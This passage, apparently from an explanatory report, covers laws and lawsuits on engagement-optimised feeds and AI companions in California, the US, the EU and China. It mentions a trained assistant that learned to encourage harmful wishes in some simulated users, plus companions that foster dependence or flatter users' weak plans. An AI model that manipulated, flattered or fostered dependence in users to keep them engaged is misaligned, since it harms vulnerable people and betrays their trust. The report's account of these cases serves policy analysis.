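The more purely a feed maximises engagement, the weaker the platform's claim may be that the feed is its own speech. A company that ranks posts by constructiveness or accuracy has a stronger claim, because it is expressing a view about what is worth reading. A government may therefore find it easier to stop platforms from ranking posts by viewing time than to require them to promote wellbeing, which would mean telling them what to value.

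California took the easier approach in its 2024 law on addictive feeds, which forbids platforms to give children feeds ranked by information about them or their past behaviour unless a parent consents. Children can still follow accounts and search for videos. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block the law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand while the case continued, reasoning that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on facts about each platform. The court did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from children by default, because the rule singled out a particular kind of content.

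The law changes what a platform may optimise in covered children's feeds, because the platform can't predict a child's engagement without information about that child. But the law doesn't give the platform a better objective, and engineers could still show every child the videos that hold most children's attention. Parents can also consent to the personalised feed, so many children may keep the same ranking as before.

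Congress has not passed a national law. The House of Representatives approved a package called the KIDS Act (unrelated to the EU proposal of that name) in summer 2026, but the Senate had not adopted it by the end of September. McKinney (2026), in *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, also for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposes it as an attempt to control Americans' browsing and private messages. Mackiewicz nevertheless thinks a national law has never looked more likely, and cites a survey in which nearly six in ten American adults supported banning under-16s from social media.

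### Laws for companions and other assistants

Few laws written for feeds fit assistants well, because an assistant has no infinite scroll to disable and can hold someone's attention by what it writes. In October 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue.

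An earlier draft of the bill would also have restricted rewards that companions give at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part. The final law requires certain messages and safeguards but still lets a company train its companion to maximise the time people spend with it. The disclosure would make no difference to the lonely man, who already knows he is talking to software, and he would not get the reminders because he is an adult.

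The EU's KIDS Act would extend safety rules to AI companions and general chatbots, and the authorities that supervise the EU's AI Act would enforce them. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or its effect, which could help a regulator deal with an assistant like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned without instructions to encourage harmful wishes in 2% of its simulated users.

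The ban is still hard to apply. A regulator would have to show that a technique was manipulative or deceptive, that it seriously impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, and that it caused significant harm or was likely to. An assistant that praises a weak business plan might meet this standard if the user invests their savings, but it's unlikely to if they only waste a weekend. An AI companion that slowly replaces a user's friends may never make a statement that a regulator could call deceptive. The AI Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but it isn't clear that loneliness would count.

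In December 2025, China's internet regulator addressed design goals more directly in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The rules would bar providers from aiming to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them dependent. Providers would also have to watch for signs of emotional dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

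These draft rules come closer than California's law to regulating what a companion pursues. But a company can train a companion to increase return visits without stating that it wants users to become dependent. To enforce the rules, officials would need to examine the training objective or measure what happens to users over months. Watching for dependence also means monitoring intimate conversations, which is especially concerning when the government can demand access to them.

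Some families have sued after a death. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbots wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the case proceed. The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the court never decided whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech.

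In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, arguing that he had misused it and that it had repeatedly directed him to seek help. It is easier to judge whether particular answers were dangerous than to judge the effects of a feed, because the transcripts show exactly what the system wrote and how the user replied. But the court must still decide what he would have done without those answers.
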